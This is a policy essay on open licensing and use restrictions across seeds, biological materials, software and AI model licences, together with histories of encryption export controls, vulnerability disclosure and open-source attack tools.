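The Open Source Seed Initiative has changed its position on whether its pledge is enforceable. In 2014 Kloppenburg called the pledge "likely not legally binding", but the initiative now says on its *Pledge a Variety* page that it has "both moral and legal force". The earlier statement is more convincing, at least for gardeners who receive seeds in an unmarked envelope and have never seen the pledge. A European group, OpenSourceSeeds, adopted a formal licence with similar terms, but Open Source Ecology's *Open Source Seeds* warns that the licence may carry less force in countries outside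 the Convention on Biological Diversity.

The American pledge found a small but respectable number of users. The initiative received more than 300 orders from 14 countries soon after it released its first seeds in April 2014. By March 2022, according to Open Source Ecology, it had 77 partner seed companies and 529 pledged varieties from 50 breeders. But Irwin Goldman, who helped to run the initiative, still planned to license many of his new vegetables in the traditional way, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Open Source Seed Pledge*. One reason to do so was to get a variety into the breeding programmes of large seed companies, which have little incentive to accept a condition that would stop them from restricting their own varieties.

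### Biological parts and the Open Material Transfer Agreement

Synthetic biologists design living things with new functions, often by combining stretches of DNA, called parts, that others have already tested. An engineered cell may contain many parts from different laboratories, so negotiating permission for each one is a nuisance.

In 2010 the BioBricks Foundation, an American non-profit, published the BioBrick Public Agreement, under which contributors promise not to enforce their intellectual property against people who use the DNA parts they share. The foundation says academic and industry scientists have contributed thousands of parts. The agreement covers what a piece of DNA does, but not the physical DNA, which researchers usually also need.

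Laboratories send each other DNA and other samples under material transfer agreements. American universities usually use the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement of 1995, or UBMTA. It spares them from drafting a new contract for every sample, but it was written for exchanges between non-profit institutions and tightly limits what the recipient can do. In 2018 the BioBricks Foundation and OpenPlant, a British research centre for plant biology, published the Open Material Transfer Agreement, or OpenMTA, to remove most of these limits.

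| | UBMTA (1995) | OpenMTA (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive material | Universities and other non-profits | Also companies and community laboratories |
| Passing the material on | Forbidden | Permitted without asking the provider |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Payment | Preparation and shipping costs only | Preparation and shipping costs only |
| Obeying the law | Required | Required |

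*Opening options for material transfer* (Kahl, Molloy and colleagues, 2018) argues that the old limits make sense for material that needs tight control but not for ordinary research tools, most of which have little commercial value. It gives the example of iGEM, a competition in which about 6,000 students a year build biological devices from shared parts. Some students want to start a company afterwards but cannot directly use the materials they developed in the competition. OpenPlant's *Towards an Open Material Transfer Agreement* describes a similar problem at Tropic Biosciences, a small British firm that edits the genes of bananas and coffee. Its university partners could obtain materials that its own staff could not use in commercial work. Such limits mostly hurt small companies, because a rich company can pay to have the DNA made from a published sequence.

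To use the OpenMTA, an institution first signs a master agreement whose terms nobody can edit. Each shipment then needs only a short implementing letter that identifies the provider, the recipient and the material. The letter also states any fee, how the provider wants to be credited, and whether it wants to hear about later transfers. Lawyers therefore have to study the terms only once. An institution that has signed can still use other contracts, such as stricter ones for valuable or sensitive samples.

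The agreement has no copyleft clause, so a company may modify a plasmid it receives and sell the new version under whatever restrictions it likes. When OpenPlant brought together scientists and lawyers in 2015 to discuss the design, some worried that people would make a trivial change to a free part and charge for it. Others saw no harm, since the original would remain free. Kahl and colleagues defend the choice as a way to attract institutions that need stricter terms for their own versions. This seems sensible given the experience with seeds, because a rule covering every descendant of a plasmid would be hard to administer and would deter companies.

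Recipients may use the material for any lawful purpose. They promise to follow good laboratory practice and obey all applicable laws, including those on safety and export control. This goes further than open software licences, because the Open Source Initiative does not let a licence make compliance with export laws a condition. If a recipient breaks the promise, the provider can sue for breach of contract, in addition to any action the authorities take.

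In practice the claim is probably worth little. Kahl and colleagues write that lawsuits over material transfer agreements are very rare and that institutions are unlikely ever to monitor compliance. The promise also binds only the recipient who made it. Because there is no copyleft clause, that recipient can pass the material on without asking for the same promise, and the provider will learn of the transfer only if it asked for reports. Some university offices wanted this information to show that people were using their work, while others did not want to track anything beyond the first transfer.

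Kahl and colleagues recommend against using the agreement for materials that are scarce or "subject to strict biosecurity regulations". This exclusion is sound, but it does not cover dangerous materials that regulators have not listed. At the 2015 meeting, a participant said that someone might distribute mislabelled or even dangerous material. OpenPlant records that nobody had a clear solution, and that people could already do this under the existing system.

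Evidence that people have used the agreement since 2018 is encouraging but limited. Stanford University sent a first batch of bacterial DNA parts to the J. Craig Venter Institute, and the BioBricks Foundation adopted the agreement for Free Genes, a project that makes DNA sequences on request and gives them away. The initial signatories included universities, companies and community laboratories.

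The most important adopter is Addgene, a non-profit in Massachusetts that stores plasmids and mails them to researchers. By 2018 it had shipped more than 950,000 plasmids to institutions in 93 countries, mostly under the UBMTA. Addgene now offers depositors the OpenMTA as an option, so that companies can receive their plasmids too. The depositor's institution has to approve, and Addgene checks whether anyone else has rights in the material. If either step fails, Addgene can still supply academic laboratories under the UBMTA. It is less clear how many depositors choose the open terms, and a university's legal office can easily refuse them.

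### Benefit and misuse

Of all these arrangements, the Medicines Patent Pool has by far the best evidence of broad benefit, and it is also one of the most restrictive. This doesn't show that the restrictions caused its success, because donors were already spending billions on HIV drugs, while nobody was waiting to buy Xerox's method for cleaning soil. But the pool does show that a sharing scheme can reach millions of people without being open to everyone, provided it doesn't exclude the people who need it. Addgene's record under the UBMTA supports the same conclusion, although the limits there did keep out small companies with good reasons to use the material.

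The people who designed these schemes considered misuse, but usually not in the sense of deliberate harm. The seed breeders feared that a company would patent their work. The companies in the Eco-Patent Commons wanted to be able to enforce their pledged patents against rivals who sued them, and the medicines pool guards against substandard medicines and sales outside the permitted countries. Patent owners can go further and forbid specific dangerous or unethical uses, as the Broad Institute has done in its gene-editing licences.

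The OpenMTA comes closest to addressing deliberate harm, mostly because of how biologists exchange samples. Someone at an institution has to approve the transfer and someone has to mail the sample, so they have a chance to ask who the recipient is. A programmer who uploads code never gets that chance. However, the agreement covers only the physical sample. Anyone who can read the DNA sequence in a public database can order a copy from a DNA synthesis company without signing a material transfer agreement, and the company's own screening, if it does any, may be the only remaining check. Some scientists at the 2015 meeting already found it easier to order DNA than to request it from a colleague.

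## Licences that forbid harmful uses

The OpenMTA allows recipients to use materials for any lawful purpose. Some programmers and AI developers have written licences that forbid particular uses, even legal ones. These licences are not open source, because the Open Source Definition rules out restrictions on fields of use. They otherwise resemble open licences, in that anyone can use the work without asking permission, as long as they avoid the forbidden uses.

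### From "Good, not Evil" to human rights

A famous early example came from Douglas Crockford, the American programmer who popularised JSON, a text format for passing data between programs. In 2002 he took the MIT licence for his JSON software and added a one-sentence condition that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil".

Crockford has said that an IBM lawyer once asked him for an exemption. The company had no plans to do evil with his code, but it could not vouch for its customers. He gave IBM and "its customers, partners, and minions" permission to use the program for evil.

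Others objected to the sentence. Debian treated software under the licence as non-free, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open source projects, told its projects to stop including such software. Their programmers had to find or write replacements, but nobody has identified anyone whom the sentence stopped from doing harm.

In 2019 the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke tried to define harmful use more concretely in her Hippocratic License, which tied the forbidden uses to human rights. It appeared during protests against technology companies that worked for US immigration authorities. The third version, from the Organization for Ethical Source and the legal non-profit Corporate Accountability Lab, takes its standards from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Labour Organization. Projects can add modules on subjects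 such as labour rights or the environment.

The third version also lets people sue a company that harmed them by using the software to commit abuses that breach the licence's standards. This addresses an old problem, since people who give software away rarely have the money or the motive to go to court. But the Organization for Ethical Source admits that nobody can be certain the licence is enforceable until a court has tested it. Corporate Accountability Lab gives adopters free legal advice but does not take on their lawsuits.

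### Restrictions that travel with AI models

AI developers adopted the idea on a much larger scale. The RAIL initiative began promoting Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) in 2019. Its paper *From RAIL to Open RAIL* reserves the name for licences that forbid certain uses and require anyone who passes on the work, or something derived from it, to impose at least the same bans. "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that users may share their own versions on any terms that keep the bans.

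BigScience, an international collaboration of researchers, was an early adopter of licences that forbid harmful uses. It released the language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that restricted the model but not the underlying source code, which already had ordinary open source terms. BigScience then published OpenRAIL-M, a general version of the licence for other models.

One of its clauses forbids people to use a model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". If someone fine-tunes the model and shares the result, this ban "MUST be included as an enforceable provision" in their own terms. Anyone who takes the fine-tuned version is then bound by the ban and has to pass it on in turn, just as copyleft licences require people to pass on freedoms.

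Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models. Since Llama 2, in 2023, the licence has allowed most companies to use the models commercially. It incorporates a separate acceptable use policy, which makes the policy binding on licensees. The policy forbids uses including warfare, harassment and the unlicensed practice of medicine.

The Llama licence also protects Meta's business. Llama 2's licence barred users from using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta lifted this ban with Llama 3.1 but required developers who built on the model to start their own models' names with "Llama". *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that the open source community has widely criticised the licence for its restrictions and because Meta can revoke it.

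### Who could sue a harasser?

Suppose a university releases a language model under OpenRAIL-M. A company fine-tunes it to write livelier messages and publishes the result. A stranger downloads the company's version and uses it to send a teacher hundreds of abusive messages. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell poses a similar case in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* and, after a close reading of the licence, says he doesn't know who could sue.

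The company's own duty is fairly clear. It had to put the bans into its terms, and it broke the university's licence if it left them out. Including them may have been enough. But under the licence, the company must also "require" its users to comply, and Mitchell could argue either that this means suing violators or that it only means writing the rule down.

It is less certain that the stranger agreed to anything. People who download Llama from Meta's official page have to click to accept the terms. US courts usually treat that as a contract, but they are more sceptical of terms behind a link that a visitor may not have noticed. Henderson and Lemley add that people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. If the stranger found the company's version on such a page, there is probably no contract.

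A developer could bring a copyright claim against someone who never agreed to the licence, but model weights probably have no copyright, because an automated process sets the numbers. Henderson and Lemley compare training a model to prompting one. The US Copyright Office likens people who write prompts to clients instructing a commissioned artist, and does not regard them as authors.

Developers have other arguments, though Henderson and Lemley consider them weak. A developer could claim copyright in the selection of training data, but taking whatever is available on the internet is hardly creative. The developer probably does own the short program that runs the model, but users can easily replace that program.

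A developer could train a model to memorise a text the developer owns, then claim that every copy of the weights contains a copy of the text. That argument would be awkward in court for a company that authors are already suing on the same theory. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of someone's work, downloading the weights makes another copy. The stranger might therefore infringe a novelist's copyright without infringing any copyright held by the university.

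Even if copyright did protect weights, using them for harassment would not necessarily infringe it. Henderson and Lemley cite *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. The game's terms banned such programs. A federal appeals court held that players who used one broke a contract but did not infringe copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying or the other rights that copyright reserves to the owner. A ban on harassment seems similarly unrelated to those rights.

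Some US courts do not let a contract substitute for missing copyright, so even a valid contract may fail there. Henderson and Lemley expect many bans on training rival models to fail for this reason. They are more hopeful about bans on harassment or impersonation, which protect people rather than the developer's market.

| Possible claim | Under copyright | Under contract |
|---|---|---|
| University against company | Only if weights have copyright | Yes, if the company accepted the licence and dropped the bans |
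| University against stranger | Only if weights have copyright, and harassment may not infringe it | Unlikely, because the stranger dealt with the company |
| Company against stranger | At most for the company's own changes, with the same doubts | Yes, if the stranger accepted the company's terms |
| Teacher against stranger | No | Only if a court finds that the licence was meant to benefit victims |

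The teacher's claim would raise the same question as the Vizio case but would be weaker, because the GPL at least includes a promise of source code to "any third party", while OpenRAIL-M has no clear equivalent for people whom a user harasses. The Hippocratic License was written to fill this gap.

Someone also has to notice the breach. The university never sees what people do with copies of its model, and the teacher sees the messages but cannot tell which model wrote them. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), who support use restrictions, say there is an urgent need for tools that show whether users obey these licences.

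In practice the teacher would do better to go to the police. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids harassment, yet many people have used the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued over this. In 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of websites that had adapted open models to make such images, but the suit relied on a California law about business practices rather than on a licence.

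### How many models carry restrictions

Most popular models have no legally enforceable use restrictions. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences covered 61.4%, including 223 models under Apache 2.0.

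Some developers' policies conflict with their licences. Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models forbids certain uses, but the company releases most of the models under Apache 2.0, which allows any use. Neither the licences nor the models' Hugging Face pages mention the policy, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample.

In a dispute the licence would probably prevail. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, sets out all the conditions for redistribution and does not require anyone to accept it, so it is not obvious how an extra ban could apply. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has a different problem with its distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. They carry the MIT licence but are also subject to the terms of whichever model DeepSeek started from, so users who read only the MIT licence could unknowingly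 break a restriction in those other terms.

McDuff and colleagues looked at a much larger and more obscure group, about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the roughly 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% had use restrictions and 61.5% had an open source licence. They describe the restrictions as increasingly popular, but an earlier study they cite found that the share of models with restrictions had passed 20% within 18 months of mid-2022. That share may since have fallen even as the number of restricted models grew.

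A restriction also has to stay attached to the model. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences came with the documents those licences require. The full licence text was missing from 95.8%, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the GitHub applications that used such models, 74.2% had both.

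The likely reason is that GitHub encourages programmers to add a licence file, whereas people who upload a model to Hugging Face usually just name the licence in its description. The audit did not cover licences with use restrictions, but leaving out the text would be a bigger problem for them. Most people know roughly what "MIT" means, but they can't guess which uses are forbidden from the name "RAIL".

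A later audit by the same group, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that when programmers built models into applications, they kept AI-specific licences, such as RAIL and Llama, only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has such a licence. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence of their own, 314 declared one that left out StarCoder's restrictions.

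The 314 programmers may not have broken StarCoder's licence, because an application can fetch the model from its original page, which still displays the licence, and use the MIT label only for its own code. But the application's users get no warning of the bans, and a court would struggle to find that they had agreed to them.

### Known breaches

In the most prominent reported breach, Chinese researchers, some at a military academy, used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military intelligence, which they described in 2024. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take back the weights, and an American company has little prospect of enforcing a licence against the Chinese army. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the allegations as evidence that the availability of the weights matters more than the wording of the licence.

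Within days of the first press reports, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors, so in practice the ban on military use depended on which country's military wanted to use the model.

Meta's takedown notices of 2023 are still the best-known attempt to enforce a Llama licence, and they concerned unauthorised copies rather than harmful uses. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms. They suggest that AI companies may be reluctant to sue. These companies often collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it, so a ruling that strengthened such terms could harm them more than it helped.

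A company that keeps its model on its own computers can enforce its rules more easily, because it can close a user's account without going to court. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build an imitation of Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president.

### Why a patent restriction binds more firmly

In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its patents on the gene-editing method CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto. The licence allowed Monsanto to use CRISPR in agriculture but not to make gene drives, which are genetic changes that pass to nearly all of an organism's offspring and so can spread through a wild population. Monsanto also could not use CRISPR to modify tobacco for smoking or to make sterile seeds that would force farmers to buy new seed every year.

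The ban on gene drives ruled out a use that could have benefited Monsanto, which sold weedkiller. Scientists had discussed using a gene drive to make resistant weeds vulnerable to weedkiller again.

A patent restricts the use of a method, not just the copying of a text. If Monsanto had used CRISPR to make a gene drive, it would have exceeded its licence, infringing the patents as well as breaking its contract. A rival that had signed no contract would also have infringed the patents by doing this. By contrast, someone who finds a model's weights on an unofficial website may have no legal obligation to the developer.

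American courts have long accepted that a patent owner can limit a licence to particular uses. In *General Talking Pictures* (1938), a manufacturer had permission to make patented amplifiers for home use but sold some for use in cinemas. The Supreme Court held that both the manufacturer and the buyer, who knew about the limit, had infringed the patents.

The Broad Institute also had practical advantages. It chose its licensee and knew where to find it, and a large seed company cannot easily release a modified plant in secret. These advantages would not help much against an unknown person in a private laboratory. The Broad Institute lets academic scientists use CRISPR for research without a written licence, so the terms it negotiated with Monsanto do not apply to some of the people best able to build a gene drive.

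AI developers would find it hard to copy this approach. Even if they patented a training method, someone who downloads a finished model does not need to repeat the training.

### Are the bans worth having?

Defenders of use restrictions rarely claim that a licence will stop a determined criminal. Mitchell argues that a credible legal threat can be a good deterrent for people who read licences and have something to lose. IBM's letter to Crockford supports this argument. Lawyers who worried about a ban on "Evil" would also worry about a detailed ban on surveillance, even one that might fail in court.

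Companies with careful lawyers are the least likely to commit fraud or harassment, but this is less true of harmful uses that are legal. For example, a respectable company may sell software that helps a government track dissidents, and its own country may have no law against this. A licence has most to offer in such cases, because the company is easy to find and has a reputation to protect. However, other companies may abandon harmless projects that come too close to what the licence forbids.

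Licences might also shape what people in the field consider acceptable. PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers models that are very open but whose licences forbid unethical uses. Chae and colleagues think acceptable use policies can create shared expectations even where nobody can enforce them. This is plausible, but Chae and colleagues list the effect on actual misuse as a question for future research. Mitchell wonders whether some developers add such terms mainly to feel better about what they release.

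Another argument for these clauses is that a breach gives websites grounds to remove a model. If someone uploads a version of an OpenRAIL-M model and advertises it for harassment, the original developer can cite the clause forbidding that use and ask Hugging Face to take the model down. But a host can put the same ban in its own terms, which uploaders accept when they open an account. The host can then remove the model regardless of its licence and whether or not copyright covers the weights.

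Critics complain that the bans are vague. McDuff and colleagues compare three harassment clauses. BigScience's covers using a model to "disparage" others, which includes writing a harsh restaurant review. Llama's lists harassment, abuse, threats and bullying, while the clause for Google's Gemma models extends to content that "may harm" an individual or group. Developers also do not always take their own rules seriously. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave medical and legal advice that their makers' policies restricted.

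The usual answer is to standardise the wording. McDuff and colleagues run a website that assembles a licence from ten mandatory clauses and a choice of fifteen optional ones, so developers don't have to write their own definitions. People created more than 300 licences with it in 14 months. But the optional clauses allow 32,768 combinations, and a lawyer would still have to read each licence to see which optional clauses it contains.

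Perens and Stallman objected that use restrictions in software pile up as programmers combine packages. The same problem is probably milder for AI models, since an application may contain hundreds of packages but only one or two models. BLOOM's licence also avoided many conflicts by not restricting the source code. Still, developers increasingly train new models on the output of several older ones, each of which may come with its own list of bans.

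Critics also object that a licence won't deter people who already ignore the criminal law, which is harder to answer. Defenders can reply that many offenders rely on businesses that can be sued, such as the image websites in the San Francisco case, although the city attorney sued those without relying on a licence.

Some experts have concluded that harmful uses should be addressed outside the licence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, which considers what AI systems must do to earn that label, opts to assess harm under separate criteria instead of relying on the licence, partly because use restrictions are so hard to enforce on later users. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly.

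California has backed a licence condition with a statute. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to build in a way of marking AI-generated content, and to make their licensees keep it. A developer who learns that a licensee has removed this feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act itself then obliges the licensee to stop using the system. This duty therefore applies even if copyright does not protect the model's weights, but it arises only if the developer discovers the removal, which is unlikely when anyone can download the model and change it in private.

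## How open software has handled code that can be used for attacks

Open licences allow any use, so efforts to keep dangerous code away from attackers have mostly relied on other means. The US government tried for years to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Security researchers developed norms for publishing the flaws they find, and websites that host code had to decide which attack tools to allow.

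### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a felony. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications from US intelligence. Police worried about losing domestic wiretaps.

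In June 1991 PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, appeared on the internet. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. He said that other people had put the program online, and he faced 51 months in prison if convicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. They gave no reason and cautioned against inferring a change of policy, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records. Critics had pointed out that anyone could legally send the same code abroad on paper. After the case ended, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a new version and rebuilt the program from it.

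Daniel Bernstein, who developed an encryption method as a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government. His program, Snuffle, filled fewer than four printed pages, and he wrote it partly to make a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string that nobody can convert back. Snuffle showed how to build encryption around such a function. Bernstein left out the function itself, so the program could not encrypt anything on its own. The State Department still told him he needed a licence to export the code, his instructions in English and, at first, even his academic paper. Posting the code online counted as export if foreigners could reach it.

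Bernstein sued in 1995, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with him. They held that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Yet officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, faced no deadline once an application reached the President, and did not have to justify a refusal in court. The dissenting judge argued that most people want encryption code to keep messages secret, not to discuss it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech.

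The majority stressed that its decision was narrow. It did not cover all software, and the judges gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that computers run. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country, so the judges did not have to weigh free speech against such a danger.

The court withdrew even this narrow ruling to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2002 a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of the remaining rules. The trial judge relied on these promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, which Bernstein complained about in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) accuses the government of easing its rules whenever a court looked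 ready to strike them down.

People often cite the case for the slogan "code is speech". Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the slogan goes far beyond the opinion. The digital rights group EFF has since used it against export controls on AI models, but Rozenshtein reads the opinion correctly. The judges protected source code because people read it, and they expressly declined to extend that protection to code that only machines read.

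### What the export rules achieved

In January 2000, before the lawsuit had ended, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let people publish encryption source code online without a review if they emailed the government its web address or a copy. The bureau estimated that this would take five minutes. Publishers did not have to screen the people who downloaded the code, and posting it did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country.

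The bureau, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has since loosened the rules further. BIS (2011) exempted ready-to-run, mass-market encryption programs that anyone can download free of charge. Under the current regulation, BIS's *Encryption items*, published source code is outside the export rules. Authors need to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", broadly meaning methods that are secret or not approved by a recognised standards body. A product is not exempt merely because it contains open-source code. In *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, BIS tells companies to assess such a product as a whole.

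The Department of Commerce once had a reasonable case that export controls on encryption would work. It argued that a small group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography, and that most other countries able to produce it shared American security interests. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides to see how far foreign suppliers had caught up. They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in a survey 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones.

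Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. But the researchers listed the products, so officials could check the count. The researchers also described how a German firm, Brokat, had won half of Europe's internet banking market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

The export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, including among people the government had no wish to stop. Washington could not restrict encryption inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration instead used export rules to influence what was sold at home, because companies disliked making one version for Americans and a weaker one for foreigners. Programmers left the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s in many browsers and websites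 after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick those browsers and websites into using it.

Criminals now routinely use strong encryption, and the police sometimes cannot break it, which is part of what officials feared. Encryption also protects banking, medical records and online shopping. Nobody has worked out how much of the criminal use depends on published source code, but so many foreign products were available that publishing one more program added little risk.

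That makes the episode an imperfect guide to other technologies. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a plan for an attack, but unlike a program that breaks into a hospital's computers, it does not carry out the attack. Controlling publication might also achieve more when only one or two groups know how to make a technology.

### When to publish a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is a correction that users have to install. Researchers who discover a vulnerability have to decide whom to tell and when.

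Under full disclosure, researchers publish everything they know about a security flaw at once. Many turned to this in the 1990s because software companies ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them. Full disclosure warns users immediately, but it also informs attackers before a patch exists. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers first tell the software's maker privately and publish once a patch is ready. However, a company under no pressure may take years to release a patch, and its customers remain exposed in the meantime.

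Some organisations compromise by setting a deadline for publishing a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes on reports of flaws, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not there is a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the software's maker issues a patch in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, to give users time to install it. Because of these deadlines, software makers know that delay will end in public embarrassment and angry customers.

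Project Zero's own figures suggest that the deadline works. In 2022 the team said that companies had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it had reported to them under the deadline since 2019. The average time they took to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. But most of these flaws were in products from Microsoft, Apple and Google, which have large security teams and faced other growing pressures over the same years. A volunteer who maintains a small program may not be able to fix flaws any faster, whatever the deadline.

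Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied a wider range of software makers in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, comparing how quickly they issued patches before and after a flaw became public. Once a flaw was public, a company that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Open-source projects issued patches faster than makers of closed software.

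Publication also speeds up attacks. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks before disclosure lasted about ten months on average and had few victims. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

A patch can reveal a flaw even if nobody publishes a description, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used decoy computers to record attacks, which rose sharply when a company patched a previously undisclosed flaw. Open-source projects can hardly avoid revealing flaws this way, since they usually make their fixes in public.

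Publication helps defenders only if they install the patch before attackers reach them. In March 2017, the volunteers behind Apache Struts, an open-source package for building websites, released a patch for a serious flaw. The American credit agency Equifax left one of its systems unpatched, and from May intruders used the flaw to take the personal data of about 147 million people. The studies of attacks rely on data from before 2012. AI models can now do much of the work of analysing a patch, so users probably have less time to install it than those figures suggest.

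### Attack tools that anyone can download

Some programs exist to carry out attacks, and many of them are open source. Criminals use them, and so do the testers whom companies hire to break into their own networks. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes the long dispute over publishing these tools. Neither side had much evidence, but opponents argued that publication saves attackers the work of writing their own tools, and supporters argued that it educates defenders, equips testers and brings newcomers into an understaffed industry.

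In *The OST map*, Paul Litvak, who worked for the Israeli security company Intezer, tried to measure how much attackers use these tools. He compiled leading open-source projects into machine code with many different settings, because the same source code can produce different machine code. He then searched a database of millions of malware samples for the resulting patterns. This could reveal borrowed code deep inside a larger program, which ordinary malware reports often miss. For tools written as scripts, he relied on security companies' existing reports.

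ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) puts the total at 129 tools. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) counts 80 projects that Litvak checked for reused code and 29 scripts, or 109 in all. Both report that attackers of every kind used the tools, from ordinary criminals to government spies. The most popular were tools for controlling a computer remotely and code for running a program inside another program's memory.

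The exceptions are more useful for anyone deciding what to publish. Attackers rarely adopted tools that took real understanding to use, even powerful ones. They also rarely used open-source code for stealing passwords, apparently because criminals already sold each other better tools, so publishing that code added little to what attackers had.

Litvak sorted the attackers into three levels of skill. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that revealed the copying. More capable criminals adapted what they took. The most sophisticated, often working for governments, combined public tools with their own or used them as cover. Turla, an espionage group, began its intrusions with the open-source tool Metasploit so that defenders who caught it early would find only a tool anyone might have used.

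The study measures how widely attackers adopted the tools, but not how much harm resulted. Some attackers would have written or bought a substitute if the free tool had not existed, and Litvak could not tell how many. The database also contains only malware that somebody has caught. Litvak did not measure how much the tools help defenders, and he told The Daily Swig that the full picture was still missing. He had doubts about the most complete remote-control tools, because they give an intruder nearly everything needed for the next attack.

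The reused code also helps defenders. Anyone can study a published tool and write a rule that detects its code in different kinds of malware. In June 2020 Intezer found software this way from Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that hardly any antivirus product had detected. Litvak advises developers to make their tools harder to use, or at least to include unusual values that defenders can look for. Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, already included such values. The advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but a skilled attacker can remove the values, and tools that are harder to use also put off honest students.

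### A vetted tool and a free one

Anyone can download Metasploit for free. Cobalt Strike does a similar job, but its owner, now called Fortra, charges thousands of dollars per user and vets buyers. If vetting worked well, we would expect criminals to use Cobalt Strike much less than Metasploit.

In 2020 the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers from which attackers could control computers they had broken into. Two security-testing tools, Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, accounted for 1,441 and 1,122 of them, together about a quarter, as Sharma reports in *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Both figures may be inflated because hired testers run similar servers, and the number of servers is a poor measure of damage. But vetting clearly did not keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals. Its source code had leaked and several versions were circulating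 online, according to Dark Reading's *Cobalt Strike & Metasploit Tools Were Attacker Favorites in 2020*.

Vetting controls only the first sale, so once a buyer or thief passes on a copy, the next user faces no check. Criminals chose both tools largely for the same reasons as honest customers. Sharma lists good documentation and graphical interfaces, which make the tools usable even for fairly inexperienced attackers.

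Keeping its rights helped Fortra take legal action against pirated copies. In 2023 it joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an association through which health organisations share security information, in suing the people behind those copies. They relied partly on copyright, and a US court let them disrupt servers that the criminals used. In 2024 Europol coordinated an operation in which internet companies took down 593 of 690 addresses linked to illegal copies. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

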